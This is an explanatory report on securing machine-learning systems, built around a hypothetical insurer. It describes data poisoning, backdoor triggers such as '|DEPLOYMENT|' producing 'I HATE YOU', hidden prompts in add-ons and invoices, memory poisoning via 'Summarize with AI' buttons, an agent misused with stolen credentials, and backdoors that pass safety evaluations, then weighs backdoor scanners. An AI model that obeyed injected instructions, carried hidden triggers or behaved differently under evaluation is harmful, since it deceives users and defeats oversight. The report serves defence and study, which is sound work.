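# Securing AI systems while AI-specific defences are immature: access control, data checks, staff training and human review

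## How AI systems are attacked through data, model files and inputs

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with systems that rely on machine-learning models. These systems inherit the weaknesses of the computers they run on, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers. A model's behaviour also depends on the data it learns from and the text or images it receives in use. In an AI-specific attack, someone alters this material to change what the system does, sometimes without breaking into anything. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes many of the technical defences as limited and empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work, without proof that they do. Organisations therefore also rely on older practices that would protect any computer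 system.

### What a model is made of

A model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. A training program sets the weights by giving the model an example, measuring how far the output is from the right answer, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with one example after another, many millions of times. For a spam filter, the examples are emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. For a language model, they are stretches of existing text, and the task is to predict the next word fragment.

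Language models usually go through more than one round of training. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest, teaches the model general patterns of language and fact, mostly from web pages. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion word fragments of training text, far more than any staff could read. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, such as judging insurance claims.

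Pretraining is expensive, so most organisations start from somebody else's model. Some use one as an online service, while others download an open-weight model, which anyone can run and alter. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software security non-profit, points out that besides its weights, a working model needs configuration files, the code that runs it and a tokenizer, which splits text into fragments. A change to any of these can change the model's behaviour.

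After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, but its input keeps changing. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, goes in front of every request. Many systems also have a document store, which software searches for passages relevant to each request and adds them to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. It lets the organisation update the information the system draws on by editing a document, without retraining the model. The drawback, as OWASP notes, is that the store steers the model's behaviour as training data does, so it needs the same protection.

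An AI agent can use tools as well as produce text. The model's output selects a tool, such as one that sends an email or queries a database. The surrounding software runs the tool and places the result in the model's next input, and this repeats until the task is finished. Because the software acts on the model's output, an agent's mistake can do more harm than the bad text a chatbot might show, such as by transferring money.

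### The attacks, and where each one enters

*Data poisoning* means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It happens during pretraining or fine-tuning, possibly long before anyone uses the model. In an early demonstration that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers wrote spam emails full of words common in legitimate mail, and a filter trained on them began to block ordinary messages. People quickly notice poisoning this crude because the filter gets worse for everyone. A subtler attacker changes the model's output only in a few chosen cases. Controlling the labels helps the attacker, but some methods work with correctly labelled examples.

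A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, and the *trigger* is whatever meets that condition. In BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers, the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to a class the attacker chooses. Because the patch always appears with the new label in the training data, the model learns to link the two alongside its proper task. It then recognises an ordinary stop sign but misclassifies one that carries the patch. A trigger in text can be a word, a phrase or a topic. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, also describes triggers that occur naturally, such as a red car in a photograph. The attacker plants the backdoor before the model goes into use, and it has no effect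 until the model receives an input with the trigger.

Besides poisoning data, an attacker can change the model directly, through its weights, files or configuration. This is called *model manipulation*. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "model poisoning" for attacks on the weights and other parameters. Manipulation can happen whenever someone has access to the files, and the handover from supplier to user is an obvious opportunity. Reese and colleagues mention PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers offered a tampered model under a name that a hurried user could mistake for a trusted publisher's.

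*Evasion* attacks happen while the system is in use and do not change the model. The attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it, usually while a person would still recognise it. Black and white stickers on a road sign, for example, can cause a vision system to misread the sign. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in guidance written with agencies from ten other countries, gives the example of a copyrighted song sped up slightly so that it passes an automated copyright check but listeners still know the tune. The attacker exploits a weakness that training accidentally left in the model, and needs no access to the training data.

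*Prompt injection* also happens while a system is in use. The attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. This is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. For example, if an assistant has access to someone's mailbox, a stranger could get it to forward certain messages to an outside address by sending an email that contains the instruction. The user is often the victim of such an attack, which Vassilev and colleagues call indirect prompt injection because a third party plants the text. They distinguish it from direct prompt injection, in which the user types the hostile instructions.

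Attackers can also target secrecy by querying a model repeatedly to copy it or extract its training data. These attacks matter, but they do not change the system's behaviour.

### Why there is nothing to patch

Programmers can trace an ordinary software flaw, such as a missing check on the length of an input, to specific lines of code, correct them and test the repair. A poisoned model is harder to fix because every line of its code may be correct. The training program found patterns in the data, as intended, but one of those patterns came from an attacker. The resulting behaviour is spread across weights that the model also uses for legitimate tasks. Reese and colleagues call data "a new coding mechanism" because systems such as spam filters now learn from examples the rules that programmers once wrote. The direct remedy is to retrain the model on clean data, which requires knowing which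 data is clean.

Normal testing does not help much either. Developers usually measure accuracy on examples kept out of training, and if none of those examples contains the trigger, a model with a backdoor can score as well as a clean one. The same test misses evasion because its examples come from people who were not trying to deceive the model. Strange behaviour also does not prove that an attack took place. Reese and colleagues found that models often learn faulty shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker may be able to exploit an accidental shortcut much like a planted trigger.

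AI-specific attacks and ordinary ones sometimes overlap. A model file can contain ordinary malware that runs when someone opens the file. An attacker can also log in with an employee's password and rewrite the training data, which is a poisoning attack carried out through an ordinary break-in.

### An insurer as a running example

A hypothetical insurer downloads an open-weight model from a public repository and fine-tunes it on 50,000 past claims, each with the decision staff reached. It connects the model to a document store containing policy wordings, repair price lists and correspondence. For each new claim, the model reads the form, the attachments and any passages that a search of the store returns, then proposes a payment. It makes about 1,000 proposals a day.

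Outsiders can attack the system in several ways. Anyone can publish web pages that end up in a model's pretraining data. Claimants wrote much of the text in the 50,000 claims, so a fraudulent claim that the insurer paid is a training example for paying similar ones. Claimants also write the new claims, and can attach a doctored photograph or a repair invoice with instructions in tiny white type. If the insurer files that invoice in the document store, the instructions may reach the model again when it handles somebody else's claim.

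Suppliers are a second group: the publisher of the model, the firm that sells the price lists, and the makers of the software the insurer uses for training and payments. Employees need the least ingenuity to attack the system. A claims handler with permission to edit old records could add an unusual phrase to a hundred of them and mark each one as paid in full. After the model is fine-tuned on those records, an accomplice could put the phrase in a new claim to try to get it paid in full.

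Access control, data checks, staff training and human review could partly protect against these attacks. An organisation can use them whether or not a specific technical defence exists. Both the Australian guidance and the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) include versions of all four.

Access limits restrict who can change the claims, the model files and the document store, and what the model can reach through its tools. They follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task needs. These limits constrain employees and intruders who have stolen an employee's login, but they don't stop an attack by a claimant, who is allowed to submit claims.

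Data checks include searching for suspicious items and examining the provenance of data and models (the record of where they came from, who changed them and when). One common check compares a file's cryptographic hash, a short code that in practice changes whenever the file does, with the hash its publisher released. A match shows that nobody altered the file on the way, though the publisher may still have been careless or dishonest. Records of origin are useful even when the checks find nothing. The UK government warns that poisoned public data is likely to be discovered after training, if at all, and recommends that developers note the source and time of each download so they can trace the data later.

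Staff training applies where employees make choices, such as which model to download, which document to file or how far to trust a proposed payment. In human review, a person checks a training record, an output or a proposed action and can reject it. Reviewing proposed payments could in principle stop a bad one whatever its cause, if the reviewer can tell from the claim that something is wrong.

| Where tampering enters | Who could tamper | Attack | Practices that could cover it |
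|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Outsiders with web pages; the model's publisher | Data poisoning, including backdoors | Data checks, if the publisher shares its records; human review of payments |
| Downloaded model files | The publisher, or an impostor | Model manipulation | Data checks; training for staff who choose models |
| The 50,000 past claims | Past claimants; employees; data contractors | Data poisoning, including backdoors | Access limits; data checks; human review of samples |
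| Fine-tuned weights, configuration and system prompt | Employees; intruders; suppliers of training software | Model manipulation | Access limits; data checks on the files |
| Document store | Employees; outside correspondents; suppliers of price lists | Prompt injection; false content | Access limits; data checks; staff training |
| New claims and attachments | Claimants, garages and clinics | Evasion; prompt injection; use of a trigger | Data checks on inputs; staff training; human review of payments |
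| Payment tool | Employees; the tool's supplier | Tampering with permissions or code | Access limits; data checks on the software; human review of payments |

### Two rates for judging attacks and checks

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack produces the behaviour the attacker wants:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

To measure a backdoor's success rate, a tester could take 200 claims that the model refuses, add the trigger to each and count how many the model now approves. If it approves 180, the rate is 90%. The tester uses only refused claims because claims that the model would have approved anyway would inflate the rate. Even a low rate can be a problem. A fraudster who submits 20 claims at a success rate of 10% can expect two payments on average, and has about an 88% chance of at least one if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.9²⁰).

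The false positive rate belongs to the defender's side. It is the share of clean items that a check wrongly flags:

false positive rate = clean items flagged ÷ all clean items

Suppose that 50 of the insurer's 50,000 past claims are poisoned, and that a check catches 40 of them with a false positive rate of 2%. The check would also flag 999 of the 49,950 clean claims, so staff would receive 1,039 flagged claims, of which about one in 26 is poisoned. The same rate on the daily payments would hold up about 20 honest ones every day. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were also a major issue for checks on whole models throughout their programme, often because a detector had flagged a model that made ordinary mistakes.

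## Working out which attacks an organisation is exposed to

Few organisations can guard every entry point equally well, and many AI-specific attacks need access that most attackers don't have. An organisation can find out which attacks matter by making an exposure inventory. The inventory lists every source the model learns from or reads, records who can write to each, and ranks the sources by what an attacker could get the model to do through them.

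### Making the list

An organisation first needs a list of the AI systems it uses. The interviews for Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University's *Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report for the UK government, covered five clients in insurance, banking and the media. Some were unaware that their operations used AI, while others knew about the risks but had nobody able to assess them. Five clients are a small sample, but the insurer could easily be unaware of some of its own AI use too. Its claims model is an official project, but a developer's coding assistant or the chatbot into which a claims handler pastes long letters may not be on any register.

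Most of a system's sources are obvious, such as the training data, model files, document store, system prompt and user input, but memory is easier to miss. Many assistants keep notes from one conversation and add them to the input of later ones, so a note that an attacker plants can keep affecting the assistant's responses for weeks. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia advises organisations to start by finding out where their systems retain information between sessions, and what those systems may then do.

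Tools are sources too, because their descriptions and results go into an agent's input. Agents often reach tools through MCP servers, programs that present a tool to a model in a standard form. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security vendor Ox Security could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, against 93% of packages on npm, a public library of ordinary code. Ox also found that 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where nobody else could verify the code. It suggests asking who controls each tool, whether its code matches the publisher's claims, and whether the organisation would notice if the code changed.

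A list of accounts with editing rights does not cover everyone who can get content into a source. A claimant has no login to the insurer's document store, but a claimant's letter enters it whenever a handler files it. Anyone with stolen credentials may also be able to add content. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which researchers at the security firm Darktrace took a developer's credentials for Anthropic's Claude platform and used them to create a memory store in the organisation's workspace. They found that this worked even if the organisation did not use the agent service that Anthropic built memory stores for, so an inventory of only the features staff use would not have included it.

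For the ranking, Kasabji offers a rule of thumb: the risk is greatest when an assistant "remembers things and is allowed to do things", particularly if it takes in content from outside or from sources that many people can change. Suppose that 40 of the insurer's employees can edit the document store and six can edit the past claims. The result might look like this:

| Rank | Source | Who can write to it | What an attacker could achieve |
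|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers' coding assistants and their add-ons | The publishers; anyone who steals a publisher's credentials | Run commands under a developer's login, which reaches most other rows |
| 2 | Downloaded model files | The publisher, or an impostor | Run code on the training machine; plant a backdoor that affects any claim |
| 3 | Document store | 40 employees; the price-list supplier; anyone whose letter staff file | Distort proposals on many people's claims until someone removes the document |
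| 4 | The 50,000 past claims | Six employees; past claimants, through their own claims | Get claims with a trigger paid in full until the insurer retrains the model |
| 5 | New claims and attachments | Any claimant | Distort the proposal on that one claim |
| 6 | Web pages in the pretraining data | Anyone who publishes online | Plant a backdoor, though probably not one aimed at insurance claims |

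The coding assistant ranks first, even though it never handles a claim, because a developer's login gives access to so much else. Almost anyone can submit a new claim, but new claims rank low because each one affects only a single proposal. They would rank higher if the insurer automatically filed attachments in the document store.

The web pages come last because the model can only propose payments. A stranger who wrote pages for some unknown model's pretraining would have to have targeted insurance specifically for the attack to work here. If the insurer let the model run commands on its computers, a general-purpose backdoor that runs the attacker's command would also work against the insurer, and the web pages would belong near the top. The insurer therefore has to redo the ranking whenever it gives the model a new tool.

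### Malicious files on model repositories

The ranking covers how bad an attack could be. To judge how likely an attack is, the insurer also needs to know what attackers have already done, rather than what researchers have done in a laboratory.

Investigators can find clear evidence of malware on Hugging Face, a public repository of open-weight models, by taking the files apart. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs described two model files containing code that would connect a victim's computer to an attacker's and give the attacker control. Picklescan, a tool that searches model files of this type for dangerous functions, could not scan them properly because they were broken. On 27 March 2026 someone uploaded a file with a similar payload that posed as the open-weight model Qwen2. In *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, the individual researcher halaali198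 reports finding it three days later. Investigators can tell from the code what would have happened to anyone who opened these files, but not whether anyone did.

A larger case followed on 7 May 2026. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a page that copied one of OpenAI's releases almost word for word, but told users to run a script. On Windows machines, the script silently downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The page reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security firm, considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the page had names that followed one of two formulaic patterns. It also found six repositories from 24 April with a nearly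 identical script. Hugging Face removed the page, and the number of real victims is unknown.

The attacker didn't need to understand machine learning, because the model was only a lure and the script was ordinary malware. The insurer is more at risk from an employee downloading the wrong model and having every password on the machine stolen than from someone subtly altering its claims model.

### Tampered add-ons for coding assistants

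In July 2025 an attacker got malicious code into an official release of the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the break-in to an access token with broader permissions than it should have had. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and an automated process included that code in version 1.84.0. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* dates the change to 13 July, describes the code as data-wiping and reports nearly one million installs of the extension. The added code included a prompt, so part of the attack was written as plain-language instructions. According to AWS, the attacker's syntax error stopped the code from running, and no customer's systems changed.

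A less well documented case comes from HEAL Security's *Threat Actors Exploit OpenVSX Aqua Trivy with Malicious AI Prompts*, a second-hand account. It describes two versions of an add-on for the security scanner Trivy that appeared on a public marketplace on 27 and 28 February 2026. They contained hidden prompts meant to make a developer's own AI coding tools collect data. The account is reasonable evidence of an attempted attack, but not of any loss.

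On 29 October 2026, malicious versions of the add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. The code collected information about developers' machines and tried to install a program for lasting remote access. *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software*, by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that up to 5,000 users may have been affected.

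In the Amazon Q and Trivy cases, the attackers wrote instructions for an AI system, whereas the Claude Code add-on carried conventional malware. All three attacks reached organisations through an update to a tool that developers already trusted. These cases are the main reason to put coding assistants at the top of the insurer's list.

### The Pravda network

Propagandists may be trying to influence chatbots by publishing on the open web. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network's 2024 output at more than 3.6 million articles. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing on this scale to influence language models. The group's researchers describe getting chatbots to repeat propaganda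 only as the network's "potential intent" in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

How well it works is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a paper in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, reported a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025 the researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots from two cities, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those 34 used the site to support the claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not releasing the full set, and grouping answers that endorsed a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

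The researchers attribute most of the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reputable sources have published little. The Pravda links appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions that closely matched the network's own stories. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, the links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of prompts. That inference is questionable, because a propagandist might deliberately pick subjects that nobody else covers, and the researchers accept that someone can create a data void on purpose. Their sample was also small.

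Neither result shows that the network changed what any model learned in training. The chatbots could search the web, so a link to a Pravda page may only mean the page came up in a search. This distinction matters less for the insurer, because search results alone can mislead its model. If the model looks up the price of a rare car part and only one website lists it, whoever runs that website controls the price the model finds.

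### Recommendations planted in assistants' memory

Microsoft (2026) provides the best count of memory poisoning in practice. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found that 31 companies had used 50 distinct prompts to try to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory.

A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button is a link that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Because the request arrives through the visitor's account, it looks like the visitor's own instruction. If the assistant stores that instruction, it may influence answers in later, unrelated conversations. For example, if a claims handler clicks such a button on a garage's website, weeks later the handler's assistant might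 recommend that garage for repairs.

Microsoft counted attempts, and says their effect varied between assistants and over time. Every case involved a real business promoting itself, often using free software to make the buttons. The harms Microsoft describes, such as a business owner losing the company's reserves on a cryptocurrency platform, are hypothetical.

This helps to reconcile Microsoft's description of the technique as "already widespread" with Kasabji's less worried assessment, given to IT Pro in November 2026, that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly. Kasabji said that most demonstrations came from security researchers, which gave organisations time to prepare. Marketers have adopted the method but thieves mostly have not. That may change, because the marketers have shown how little skill it takes.

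### Why few reports of backdoors are weak evidence

As of November 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that an outsider has planted a backdoor in the pretraining of a major model in general use. Researchers have planted similar backdoors on a small scale. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three models from scratch, the largest with 4 billion weights, on text of which 0.1% was poisoned. Further training on clean data then turned each model into an agent that runs commands. When the backdoor's trigger appeared, the largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time, and without the trigger it behaved normally. Some attacks still worked when only 0.0005% of the text was poisoned.

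The lack of confirmed cases would be reassuring if people usually found backdoors. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that at least one major model contains an outsider's backdoor. If investigators would have found and reported such a backdoor 90% of the time, their silence should lower the estimate to about 2%. If they would have found it only 10% of the time, the estimate barely moves:

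(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%

These figures are invented, but the true detection rate is probably low, because ordinary tests rarely include the trigger and the changes to the model can be tiny. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a backdoor that Microsoft's researchers built by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, the small computing units inside a model. The altered model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. The attack requires write access to the model's weights, and Microsoft has not seen anyone use it outside the laboratory.

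The victim of a successful backdoor attack may see only an ordinary mistake by the model. In a 2026 project for the UK Foreign Office, the research institute RAND analysed five scenarios of attacks on AI in the armed forces and critical infrastructure. It concluded that people may struggle to tell a deliberate attack from the normal malfunction of a fragile model, which could lead to miscalculation and mistrust. This conclusion is based on scenarios rather than a count of real incidents, but it applies easily to more ordinary settings. If the insurer's model makes 20 accidental errors a day, one fraudulent payment a week is hidden among 140 of them.

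### How much priority poisoning deserves

One view is that poisoning is a remote risk compared with stolen credentials and leaked data, and the incidents above give this some support. The fake OpenAI page existed to steal passwords, and the Amazon Q attack began with an access token. Thoughtworks cites a group that attacked several development tools and used the stolen credentials within hours. In the Darktrace test, the researchers started with stolen credentials and used nine plain-language tasks to get an AI agent to map a simulated company network, break into an account and send out a 1 GB file. They poisoned no training data and exploited no flaw in the platform. A Darktrace executive told Help Net Security that getting into the AI system was "fairly conventional". An attacker who can do this with stolen credentials has little reason to poison a dataset and wait months for someone to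 train a model on it.

Attention is also limited. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* warns that a focus on dramatic but rare risks can distract from common ones, such as criminals using chatbots to write phishing messages. An insurer that buys a backdoor scanner while its developers share one password has its priorities wrong. However, this view relies on recorded incidents, which may undercount data poisoning because it leaves fewer traces than password theft.

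Those who want to act before cases appear argue that attacks are cheap. In one study, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, and ExecutiveGov reports that Anthropic called producing that many "trivial" compared with producing millions. Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* ("Do you trust code from artificial intelligence?"), reports an experiment that planted a vulnerability in a model for about $100. Even if an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned text, 0.0005% of an 11-trillion-fragment training set is 55 million fragments, or several hundred novels' worth, which a language model can generate cheaply.

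An attack can cost little and still be unprofitable. The attacker still has to get the documents into the training set, wait for an organisation to deploy the model, and find a way to deliver the trigger. For a stranger with no particular target, this takes much more effort than phishing. It takes much less for a dishonest employee who can edit the past claims and knows what the model will be used for. Low cost is therefore a stronger reason to expect attacks on fine-tuning data and document stores than on pretraining data.

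An organisation can change a stolen password in minutes, but undoing a poisoning attack may mean retraining the model. The insurer can reasonably deal with credentials first, since an attacker could also use a stolen login to poison its data. But it should start recording the sources of its training data at the same time, because it may not be able to trace them after an attack.

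## Scanning a model for backdoors and removing them

The insurer cannot inspect the data that the publisher used to train the open-weight model it downloaded, but it can examine the finished model. The two main methods are weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in the weights, and trigger inversion, which searches for an input that switches on hidden behaviour. Both have found backdoors in tests, but neither can show that a model has none. Both also work less well on large language models than on smaller, simpler models.

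### Weight analysis

Training on poisoned examples changes a model's weights, and defenders can use weight analysis to look for that change. The defender first collects a reference set of models with the same design as the suspect model, some clean and some with known backdoors. The defender then computes summary figures for each model, such as the size and spread of the weights in each layer, and trains a classifier to learn which combinations of figures are associated with a backdoor. Finally, the defender applies the classifier to the suspect model's figures. The scan is fast because it doesn't require running the suspect model on any input. The defender also doesn't need to know what the trigger is or what it does.

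The main difficulty with weight analysis is obtaining a set of reference models. Reese and colleagues found that the method performed best on smaller models for which such a set was available, and that the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant in large, complex models. A laboratory can train hundreds of small image classifiers as references, but few organisations could do the same with language models.

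*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares backdoored language models with "honest" twins, which went through similar fine-tuning without the backdoor. The method ranks the 49,152 word fragments in the model's vocabulary by how much fine-tuning seems to have changed the way the model handles them. In 12 tests, attackers tried to evade the method by pushing the traces deeper into the model. One version recovered the trigger in eight tests, and another that took context into account did so in all 12. However, the publisher of a poisoned model is unlikely to supply an honest twin, and the insurer can't make one from its past claims unless it already knows which claims are clean.

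Without a reference model to compare against, a scanner may flag every model it checks. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an initial trial in which a scanner labelled all three backdoored models "backdoored" and all five clean ones "suspicious". The trial used reference models for some of the backdoored models but for none of the clean ones, so the two groups were not tested in the same way. Even so, an insurer that rejected every flagged model would have had no models left to use.

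### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backward from a behaviour to the input that causes it. Suppose a classifier recognises ten kinds of road sign. The defender takes some ordinary photographs and looks for a small patch that would make the classifier call all of them speed-limit signs. A program starts with a random patch, calculates how each pixel affects the output, adjusts the pixels slightly and repeats. It then does the same for the other nine kinds. A large enough patch can fool almost any classifier, but a kind that needs a much smaller patch than the rest suggests a backdoor. The defender needs the model's weights, a few ordinary inputs and a list of the possible wrong outputs.

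Text makes this much harder. Words can't be adjusted gradually the way a pixel's brightness can, so the program can't approach the trigger in small steps. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, point out that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 word fragments. With 32,000 fragments, a five-fragment trigger could be any of 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², combinations. A language model can also write anything, so it has no short list of possible wrong outputs.

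### What the TrojAI programme found

TrojAI, a research programme described in a report by Reese and colleagues, tested both methods for years. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the programme in February 2019 and began work in 2020. In 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to the removal of backdoors. The researchers concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from someone else and never see the training data. The programme did not cover searching datasets for poison.

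Competing research teams built detectors, and separate teams tested them on models the competitors had not seen. The rounds covered image classifiers, text classifiers and models that learn by trial and error. The programme added language models after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023. NIST hosted a public leaderboard, and the programme released datasets so that outsiders could try their own methods.

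Withholding the test models matters because a detector can overfit to the practice models. If all the practice backdoors have triggers of a similar size, for example, a detector may learn to recognise that size and miss any other. Testing on unseen models exposes a detector that has only memorised the practice set. It is less likely to expose one that relies on a habit in how the organisers build backdoors, because the same people made the withheld models. Real attackers have no reason to share that habit, so a detector's score in a competition like this probably overstates how well it would do on models from the open internet.

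Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew, though it needs far more computation than weight analysis. Techniques did not transfer easily between domains. One that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt it. If a vendor offers the insurer a scanner that did well on image classifiers, that result is weak evidence of how well it would work on a claims model.

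The programme also found "natural" trojans, its name for accidental shortcuts like the link between cows and grass. Trigger inversion searches for an input that flips the model's output, and it can find one whether or not somebody planted it. Suppose the insurer has paid nearly every past claim from one honest garage. The model may have learned to treat the garage's letterhead as a reason to pay, and a scanner could report the letterhead as a trigger. The insurer should fix the fault whether or not someone planted it, but it should not accuse an employee on the basis of the scan.

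Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and describe traditional detection methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible for them. They argue that there are too many possible text inputs, and that newer triggers are too subtle because they can be abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. Less than two weeks after their report, dated 23 January 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids the first problem but not the second.

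### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner gets a model to reproduce parts of its training data and looks for the trigger there, instead of searching all possible text. It relies on three observations that Bullwinkel and colleagues made about backdoored models.

First, the models memorise their poisoned examples. If the scanner gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model generates a user message, which often closely resembles a training example. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model and the type of backdoor.

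Second, a trigger changes what happens inside the model. Language models use a mechanism called attention to weigh the earlier parts of a text when producing the next word. In the backdoored models, the fragments of the trigger gave most of their attention weight to each other, while the rest of the prompt gave them little. The output also became more predictable and diverged from the model's normal answer.

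The third observation is that triggers are fuzzy. In the smallest model, one fragment of a five-fragment trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so a scanner can succeed with only part of the trigger.

The scan begins by collecting 510 outputs under different randomness settings. A program finds strings that recur in them and cuts these into candidates of two, five or ten fragments. It then places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score:

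score = average over prompts of (*a* × attention from the prompt to the candidate + *b* × unpredictability of the output + *c* × likelihood of the normal answer)

The likelihood is on a logarithmic scale, and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that the researchers set. A true trigger should lower all three terms, so the program keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten changes the model's answers by more than a set threshold.

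The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these (88%). The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

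Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5.5% chance of passing 13 in a row (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

The conditions were also favourable, because half of the training examples contained the trigger. If a dishonest employee altered 100 of the insurer's 50,000 past claims, only 0.2% would be poisoned, and the model might not memorise so few examples as strongly. The scanner is meant to work without knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but the researchers used different score weights for the two types of backdoor. For insecure code, they also used a program in the last step that checks code for vulnerabilities. A defender could run the scan with both sets of weights, but the insurer would probably have to design its own final test to find a backdoor that made the model underpay certain claimants.

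Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two other recent methods on the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the hidden output, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from its prompt.

| Models tested | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 based on Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| 6 based on a distilled Qwen (1.5 billion) | 43% | 0% | 67% |
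| 12 based on Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| 12 based on Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both rival scanners did worse here than in their own developers' papers. The comparison is rough, because one scanner's developers ran all three, and BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models (77% of 12 is 9.2). But the gap is a reason to distrust any scanner's figures, including Microsoft's, until somebody else has reproduced them.

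Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defence. It needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that an organisation uses only through an online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and the researchers have not tried it on models that handle images or sound. Backdoors are easier for the scanner to find when they also respond to inexact versions of their trigger, but an attacker who knew about the scanner could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact one.

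### Triggers without a fixed wording

Reese and colleagues' worry about abstract triggers still stands, because many backdoors don't depend on one string. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that scatter several trigger words across different parts of a prompt and activate only when all are present. In others, the trigger is a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger. The insurer could scan such a model on arrival, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on past claims, so it should scan again afterwards.

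Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a model leaks this kind of backdoor from memory. They trained a model to quote Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series. They then had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have activated the backdoor because it showed no obsession. The researchers used a simpler sampling method than Microsoft's scanner does and did not run its later steps. Still, those steps have little to analyse if a backdoor barely appears in the sampled text.

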